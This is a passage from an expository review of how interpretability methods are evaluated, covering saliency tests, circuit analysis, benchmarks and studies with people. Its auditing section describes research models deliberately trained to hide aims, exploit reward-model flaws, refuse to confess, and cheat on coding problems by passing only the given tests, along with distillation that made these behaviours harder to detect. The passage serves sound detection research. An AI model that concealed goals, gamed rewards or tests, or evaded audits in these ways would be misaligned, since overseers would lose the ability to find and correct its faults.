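2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

Because the new network has learned from images with missing pixels, the missing pixels alone should no longer cause errors. Hooker and colleagues first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were useful. They used the worst possible ranking, which put all the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted inputs, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had deleted all 12 useless inputs.

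The tests used three large sets of photographs, with five networks trained for each setting. Three common explanation methods, including plain gradient maps, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, did much better than random.

The main objection is that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the explanation describes. In the earlier example of the hospital whose two blood pressure devices always agree, the model might use only the first device's reading. A faithful explanation would then rank that reading highest. After ROAR deletes it, the new model can use the second device's reading instead, so accuracy stays the same and the correct explanation appears to fail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone.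 They recommend testing several levels of deletion, which would reveal a sudden drop but would not identify the copy the original model used.

The shape of the deleted area can also affect the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph without using any explanation to choose the pixels. The retrained network was 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can make up for scattered gaps much more easily than for one large hole.

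A researcher can improve a map's ROAR score by blurring the map, which makes the deleted pixels clump together. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet Song and colleagues found that it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version designed to reduce ROAR's problems. Some of the improvements were very small, but the pattern was consistent. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of that success may therefore come from the shape of the maps.

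### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations depend on the model. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after each step. If a map stays the same even after all the weights have been randomized, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

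In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about how images relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and its maps did not change in the first test, no matter how many layers were random.

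Two other methods gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of the network's layers, the correlation between the old and new map values dropped to around zero, but people could still see the outline of a bird in the maps. These methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible regardless of what the network has learned.

The tests also reveal a weakness in measures of explanation drift. A method that ignores the model would produce the same map after every update, so it would score perfectly on any measure of stability. Before using stable maps as evidence that an update preserved a model's reasoning, the model's owner should check that the maps would change if the reasoning did.

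*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the first test depends on the images. If each photograph shows one object on a plain background, a faithful map and a map from a random network may both highlight the object. To avoid this, the study used images with two objects and trained networks to base the label on only one. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, since its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network.

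Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a method is accurate. A program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. The tests can show only that a method is unsuitable. Researchers have looked for evidence of accuracy in models with planted rules, where they know the right explanation in advance, and in experiments on a network's internal activations.

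### Changing activations inside the network

The basic experiment on a circuit is a kind of ablation called *activation patching*. Researchers replace the activations of some components with reference values and let the rest of the network continue as usual. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components, S, as:

*effect = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)*

M is a measure of the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. The reference values often come from a second input that differs from the first in one relevant detail.

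In the string-closing circuit described earlier, a researcher could run the model on a single-quoted string and replace the quote type classifier's activation with its value from a double-quoted string. If the model becomes much less likely to predict a closing single quote, the classifier helps cause that prediction. *Path patching* replaces only the signal along one connection, which helps show where the information goes next.

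Testing every connection separately is slow in a large network. *Edge attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates can be wrong when components interact, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing them with the effects of real patching.

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Two other methods test hypotheses about what a component computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one component holds the sum of the first two. She runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces the component's activation with the activation it had on another problem.

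In an *interchange intervention*, she uses a problem with a different sum and predicts how the answer will change. In *causal scrubbing*, she uses a problem that her hypothesis treats as equivalent and predicts that the answer will stay the same. The table compares her hypothesis with the possibility that the component holds only the first number.

| Test | Problem that supplies the activation | Answer if the component holds the sum | Answer if it holds the first number |
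|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | 4 + 5 + 1 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Causal scrubbing | 0 + 3 + 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 |

Both tests can tell these two possibilities apart. But if the component had no effect on the answer, causal scrubbing of this component alone would still give 6, as the hypothesis predicts. The interchange intervention would reveal the mistake, because it would give 6 instead of the predicted 12. However, researchers can use causal scrubbing to test a whole hypothesis at once. For each part of the network, they substitute activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent for that part, and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

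### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues turn these ideas into two scores, using averages over many inputs:

- *necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit replaced / normal score)*
- *sufficiency = score with everything except the circuit replaced / normal score*

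Suppose a model normally scores 4.0 on a task. When researchers replace the circuit's activations with reference values, the score falls to 0.8, so necessity is 1 − 0.8 / 4.0 = 0.8. When they leave the circuit alone and replace everything else, the score is 3.0, so sufficiency is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. The two results don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate experiments.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, so Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both experiments with random sets of components of the same size as the circuit. If replacing a random set usually leaves a score of 3.8, its necessity is 0.05, and the circuit's 0.8 is impressive. If replacing a random set usually leaves a score of 1.0, its necessity is 0.75, and the circuit is hardly better than a random choice. The second result could happen if the circuit contained a large part of the network,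 or if the network failed whenever anything was missing.

Random sets also help when a circuit that does nothing would still score above zero. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 90%. A circuit that does nothing would give the right answer 50%, so its sufficiency would be 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. A random set would probably get a similar score, which would show the researcher that 0.56 is no better than chance.

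A third score, *specificity*, measures how specific the circuit's effect is to the target behaviour. It is the size of the effect on the target divided by the total size of the effects on the target and a chosen set of other behaviours. In the example, replacing the circuit lowers the target score by 3.2. If it also lowers the scores on two other tasks by 0.4 each, specificity is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. If it lowers them by 3.2 each, specificity is a third, and the circuit may be doing something the model needs for every task.

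### How reference values change the result

Suppose the circuit has a single component, and the model's score is 0.8 times that component's activation. On the test input, the activation is 5, so the score is 4.0. Whether the component counts as necessary depends on the value the researchers choose to replace the 5.

| Reference value | Activation | Score | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an input with one detail changed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
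| Average over the data | 4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The circuit is the same in each row, but one researcher could report that it is essential and another that it hardly matters, depending on which replacement activation they used. Using the activation from the changed input removes only the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Using the average removes what is unusual about this input but keeps what is typical, so a component that is always active looks unimportant. Using zero removes everything, but the component may never have an activation of zero in normal use. If so, the rest of the network receives a signal it has not learned to handle, as an image classifier does when parts of an image are replaced with grey.

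Drori faced the same choice between zero and the average when pruning weight-sparse models. No replacement value is right for every purpose, so a circuit's score should come with a description of the one used. A result is more convincing if it holds for several reasonable replacement values.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Circuits are hard to evaluate when a network has two routes to an answer, just as selected words were hard to evaluate with the two phrases in the film review. If either of two circuits can close a string correctly without the other, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. A researcher who finds the first circuit and tests only sufficiency would conclude that it explains the behaviour, and another researcher might conclude the same about the second. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly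 because behaviours often depend on redundant routes. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Small networks allow a more systematic check because researchers can list all the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for networks that compute simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the same network. A larger network has far more candidates, so finding one that passes does not show that it is the only one.

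Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem of interpretation with a hypothetical translation model. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "male", and no test on similar sentences can distinguish the two. The difference matters because, under the first interpretation, the model infers gender from profession. A researcher would need sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs to tell which interpretation is right.

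Sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automatic scoring method rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "bank" always produces similar activations, an autoencoder can find a feature for "bank" even though the model can't use the word for anything.

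As with the edge detector, a language-model feature that people can easily name may describe a pattern in the text and reveal nothing about what the model learned in training. Researchers can check by training a second autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights, but Barez and colleagues complain that many papers leave out such comparisons. Features from a trained network may still be useful if changing them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way.

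The features also depend on chance, because an autoencoder begins training with random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that changing the seed changes which features are learned, even when the data stays the same (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). They compare two dictionaries by pairing up their features so that the total similarity between partners is as high as possible.

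Barez and colleagues calculate a stability score by averaging the similarity over all pairs of runs. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.4. A low score undermines any claim that one dictionary lists the model's own concepts. It doesn't mean that every feature is false, because two dictionaries may divide up the same activations in different but useful ways, like the equally accurate models in a Rashomon set. A feature that appears with most seeds is a safer basis for further work than one that appears only once.

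The data used to train an autoencoder also matter. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a "refusal" feature using chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

### Which standards should an explanation meet?

Each test misses something, so Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of a model's internal mechanisms in five ways and reporting all the results, including unfavourable ones.

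| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions | Correlation between the scores and the effects of patching |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for | Share of inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement across seeds or paraphrases |
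| Causal validity | Whether the components cause this behaviour in particular | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's output |

They acknowledge that other measures could be just as reasonable, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing everything may take too many resources for large studies. The last dimension needs experiments with people, which are slow and give results that depend on who takes part.

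Lee and colleagues set three standards that they take from science. A claim should be *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, so that researchers find the same mechanism again in other runs and on other kinds of input. It should also be *predictive*, which means that it leads to correct expectations about situations nobody has tested yet. They rate four families of methods:

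| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they cover whole families of methods that vary a great deal. Probes, for example, are rated "yes", and a probe may give consistent results on one version of a model, but many of Duan's probes stopped working well after fine-tuning.

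Fazl Barez is an author of both papers, which agree that explanations need causal tests and should survive a change of random seed, but differ in emphasis. Probes have the best record in Lee and colleagues' table because nothing counts clearly against them, but Barez and colleagues also want interventions before anyone uses a probe to draw conclusions about the model's mechanism. Dingeto's result supports this stricter view.

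The papers also differ on whether people must be able to understand an explanation. Barez and colleagues make this a separate requirement, so a circuit that passed every causal test would still fall short if nobody could use it. Lee and colleagues do not require it and care more about whether an interpretation predicts failures on unfamiliar inputs. A circuit could score well on necessity and sufficiency for a fixed set of prompts without predicting those failures.

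Correctly predicting a model's mistakes is harder to do by accident than scoring well on the prompts used to find a circuit. Drori's pruning program found a circuit even for a nonsense task. Gao and colleagues, however, used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made.

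## Can the tools recover a rule that was planted in a model?

Nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary network in advance because, as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how the network learns and not what it learns. Some researchers therefore build a rule they have chosen into a network and test whether an interpretability tool can find it.

Researchers can compile a program into a transformer's weights, train a network to follow a known circuit, or fine-tune a rule or hidden aim into an existing language model. They know the mechanism of a compiled model most completely, but such a model looks the least like a real network. A fine-tuned model is more realistic, but its developers don't know how its weights carry out what they taught it.

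### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to neuron layers and attention heads.

Their main example calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx", the values are:

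| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A neuron layer computes the middle row. An attention head then averages that row over the current token and all earlier ones to get the bottom row. The model keeps 14 numbers for each token: 12 for the input, one for the middle row and one for the bottom row. A researcher therefore knows what every number means and which layer writes it, and can tell that a tool is wrong if it reports that the attention head counts the letter a.

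In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that compiled models differ too much from trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activations, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a linear map that compresses the activations into fewer numbers. The compressed models dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition. Gupta and colleagues reply that the parts of the model that were entirely zero are still there after compression.

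### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench trains a new network to follow a known circuit. The training program assigns each part of the circuit to a component of the network, performs interchange interventions on those components, and penalises the network if its answer then differs from what the circuit predicts.

The program never tests the other components, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, with component A holding 3x. Components B and C are not in the planned circuit, but B adds x and C subtracts it. For x = 1, the network gives 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is right. If the program sets A to the value it would have for x = 5, the answer is 15 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 17, also as planned. But if someone sets B to its value for x = 5, the answer becomes 3 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9, when it should still be 5. The answer key would then be wrong, and a tool that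 correctly listed B as part of the circuit would lose marks.

Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a further penalty whenever replacing an unassigned component changes the answer. They produced 86 small transformers this way, 85 of them from Tracr programs. The 86th completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models' weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's do.

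Gupta and colleagues compared circuit-finding tools on the 16 main models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier work on circuits that people had found by hand could not establish which of the two was better. Plain edge attribution patching, the fast gradient-based estimate, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

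Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, because a tool that can't find the circuit in such a small model is unlikely to succeed in a large one. The benchmark may be unfair to gradient methods, though. Its models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every intervention test, so plain attribution patching might work better on an ordinary network. The answer key is also flawed, because some components outside the planned circuits affected the output when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zero.

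### Benchmarks for circuits and concepts

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares tools on real language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In the first part of the benchmark, each tool produces circuits of several sizes. The benchmark then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserves, where 1 means all of it. The *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between this figure and 1, so 0 is best.

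No answer key exists for these models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained one InterpBench-style model with a known circuit. For that model, the score is the chance that a tool ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give both kinds of result for the task about Mary and John:

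| Method | Distance on GPT-2 (0 is best) | Recovery of the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with changed inputs | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Same, averaging gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Same, averaging gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The method that uses averages has by far the worst distance of the four real methods but the second-best score for recovering the planted circuit. This may be partly because the distance test uses changed inputs, which favours tools that do the same. With only one planted model, the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Still, the mismatch fits Drori's finding that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour in the wrong way.

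In the shared task, other researchers tried to improve on these results. Averaging the scores of several tools helped, as did dropping connections whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. The distance often fell by only about 0.01, because the best existing methods were already close to 0. Some of the new methods were unreliable. One that traces whole paths through the network had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on a Qwen model, not much better than random scores.

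The second part of MIB tests whether a tool can find where a model represents a particular concept. One of its datasets, RAVEL, contains facts about cities. Suppose a tool identifies part of the model's activations as representing a city's continent. A researcher can run the model on a prompt about Paris and replace that part with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there. If the language changes too, the tool has failed to separate the two attributes.

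Mueller and colleagues found that a supervised method, distributed alignment search, did best. It uses examples of how the answer should change to learn which directions in the activations to swap. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the network's neurons. In the shared task, one team improved on the earlier results by allowing nonlinear relationships between activations and concepts. Supervised methods need a researcher to name the concept first, while researchers can use an autoencoder to find candidate concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

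### Hidden rules and false explanations

A tool can also appear to find a rule that a researcher could have learned by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando*. To control for it, they trained some models to explain themselves truthfully, others to explain themselves falsely, and others to give no explanation.

Each model answers one of three yes/no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The input has ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower. The hidden rule is a random decision tree with one to four levels of tests. A tree with three levels uses three of the ten fields, and every path through it tests all three.

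Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time on new inputs. Each model also had one of three kinds of training:

- *No explanation*: The model learned only the answers.
- *Faithful*: It learned to add a reason from the true rule, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
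- *Unfaithful*: It learned to add a reason from a second tree that used entirely different fields.

Twenty models for each combination of setting, tree depth and kind of explanation make 720 in total.

The test gives GPT-5.1 ten random inputs with the model's answers, and usually the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 uses it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. A tool is useful if it makes these predictions more accurate. For comparison, one version of the test replaces the tool's output with the model's own explanation. To get this explanation, the program starts the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue.

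### How much could a tool add?

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

*gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)*

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what someone could already get from that input, the labelled examples and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. When yes and no are equally likely, the answer has an uncertainty of about 0.693 nats. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or five percentage points. If the model has already explained its whole rule truthfully, *I* is zero and the tool can add nothing.

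The proof has three steps:

1. The best predictor always gives the more likely answer. If the probability of "yes" is p, it is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.
2. The tool's output changes p, and average accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the average change in p is at most √(I / 2).

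Suppose the probability of "yes" is 60% without the tool, and the tool's output changes it to 80% half the time and 40% the other half. Without the tool, the best predictor is right 60% of the time. With it, the predictor is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, where it switches to "no". The average is 70%, a gain of 10 points. The tool adds about 0.086 nats of information, so the limit is about 21 points, roughly twice the real gain. If the tool changed the probability only to 65% or 55%, accuracy would not improve, because the best guess would always be "yes".

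The limit applies to an ideal predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not one. A tool's output could help GPT-5.1 by more than the formula allows by highlighting a pattern that was already in the ten examples. A small gain in the experiment therefore does not prove that the tool revealed anything new.

### Which tools helped in Pando

The table gives the average accuracy on new inputs, in per cent. The last row is for a simple program that samples many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It uses no language model and no information from inside the network, but it relies on the fact that the rule is a decision tree.

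| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree-voting program | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

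The model's own explanation was more useful than any tool when it was true, but a false explanation led to slightly worse predictions than the examples alone.

Only gradient methods helped consistently. Plain gradients score words much as the gradient maps described earlier score pixels. Relevance patching modifies the gradient calculation to better estimate each word's contribution. Where the models gave no explanation or a false one, these methods added roughly three to five points. The *logit lens*, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict, had little effect. Autoencoder features also had little effect, and circuit tracing sometimes reduced accuracy.

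The gains from the gradient methods look less impressive next to the tree-voting program, which did about as well as plain gradients and, on models with false explanations, came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. GPT-5.1 might not have needed some of the help from the gradient methods if it had made better use of the examples.

Gradients were better at showing which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if the proposed rule includes the right fields and few wrong ones. On models without explanations, relevance patching raised the average F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four-level trees, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A four-level tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves, so ten examples can't reach every leaf, and knowing the right fields does not provide the missing thresholds.

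To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several of them gave to the yes/no-type fields in the car models, such as brand and colour. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after accounting for the field's identity and value. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and whether the field belonged to the rule added only 2%. If a tool gives "brand" a high score in every model, the score can't be used to tell which models use the brand. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tools mostly reflect how the model represents the task, while gradients reflect how it makes the decision.

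Claude Code, a coding agent, spent about 25 hours trying to build a better method. It tested 78 versions, but the best was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error.

These results come from one small model, shallow trees and inputs that state every relevant field. That setting suits gradients, which score each part of an input, but it may not suit autoencoders, which are meant to find concepts that the input does not name. The autoencoders also came from a ready-made collection, so they may have been out of date for the fine-tuned models.

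The language model that read each tool's output could also have missed a useful signal. This is unlikely to explain the autoencoders' poor results, because in the variance analysis their scores separated relevant fields from irrelevant ones no better than chance. Circuit tracing was not part of that analysis. Its output was so long that the program had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens, so a better summary might have helped. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is a fair warning about the current tools, but a method that looks for unstated concepts still needs to be tested on a rule about such concepts.

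### Looking for a hidden aim

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this aim, and three identified it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, note that autoencoder features helped teams identify the aim. But the teams also used other techniques, so their success does not show how much the autoencoders helped.

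Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only researchers from Anthropic.

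They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either on conversations with the revealing parts removed or with a stricter method, KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

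The three best tools got text from the model without examining its internals. One makes the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third chooses the first words of its answer. These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to use them by itself, but success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them.

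For tools that use activations, the result depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited conversations | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Edited conversations | Roughly 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

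Internal tools still made a large difference in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. On the easiest version, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about AI policy. It found the behaviour in 14 attempts with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. For the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, but making the model write user messages exposed the behaviour in nearly every attempt. The users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic.

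A tool can find useful evidence without helping the auditing agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, the tool distracted the agent. Steering the audited model towards honesty made that model confess to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent could also fail to recognise what good evidence meant. One audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features about programming problems and their inputs and outputs, but the agent then asked general questions about coding.

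These results therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and a more capable agent might gain more from the same evidence. Unlike Pando, AuditBench does not tightly limit the number of prompts, so chatting with the model can reveal much of what an internal tool would have found.

Recovery also depends on which behaviour was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that handle clinical cases and had an agent look for them. Three internal tools all helped the agent find racial bias, but steering lowered its recovery score for age bias by 0.21. With prompts alone, the agent did much better when the model tended to mention its bias openly.

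### Does it matter how the rule was planted?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in its activations, which would make the tools look better in these tests than on a fault that developed naturally. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same behaviour in different ways. They trained 61 models, each with about 1 billion parameters, to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions.

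Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents, and others from pairs of good and bad answers, using a method called DPO. In the most realistic version, the researchers mixed the behaviour into the DPO data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, because an auditor would find a stronger behaviour more easily.

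Even so, the tools' success varied widely. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret. No other training method was consistently easy or hard, and the methods' ranking by difficulty changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Reordering the training data made little difference, so chance during training is unlikely to explain the pattern. Autoencoders produced so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

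Szablewski and colleagues then used distillation to make the behaviour harder to find. They trained a clean model on answers from a model that had already learned the behaviour, until the clean model showed it about as often. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. When the original model had been trained with DPO, the rate for the distilled models was 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves its own traces. Distilled models are trained only on ordinary answers that contain the behaviour, not on those texts.

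The tools usually did best with model diffing, but an auditor who receives only the finished model may have no earlier version to compare it with.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, including distilled ones. Their models are small and the planted behaviours harmless, so these effects could differ in size for deception in a large model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures how much a tool helps an agent, notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Planted rules can reveal that a tool misses a known answer, but a tool that finds the answer still needs to be tested on behaviour that nobody planted.

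## Do explanations help people predict and correct a model?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the doctor or loan officer who reads it, so researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether it helps. In these experiments, explanations have sometimes helped people predict what a model will do. They have rarely helped people notice that a model is wrong, and in some experiments they made people worse at noticing.

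### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do their real task or part of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without explanations while researchers count the errors. This method gives the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful, but it takes up experts' time and the results may not apply to other tasks. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) came close to this kind of evaluation with a study in which a group that included professional fraud analysts reviewed cases with a model's help.

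In *human-grounded* evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task that resembles the real one. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online to judge explanations from bird classifiers. Such experiments can be large and cheap; one of theirs had 50 participants and cost $70. These experiments can show whether people understand a type of explanation, but not whether that understanding would help an expert at work.

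*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a proxy measure instead of experiments with people. Examples include deletion tests and comparing GOSDT's and CART's trees by their number of leaves. These measures are fast and easy to repeat, but they don't measure usefulness unless the proxy matches what people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think they are most appropriate for types of model that experiments with people have already validated.

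### Forward simulation

In a forward simulation test, a person uses what she has learned about a model to predict its output on a new input. The score for an explanation is:

*gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans, and three groups of people each predict its decisions on 20 new applications. Beforehand, the groups study different material:

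| What the group studied | Correct predictions out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50% |
| 16 old applications with the model's decisions | 14 | 70% |
| The same applications and decisions, with explanations | 15 | 75% |

People can learn a lot about a model just by watching what it does. Of the 25-percentage-point gain between the first and last groups, 20 points came from seeing the model's decisions and five from the explanations. A researcher who compared only those two groups could not separate the two effects, so the control group has to see the same model outputs as the group with explanations.

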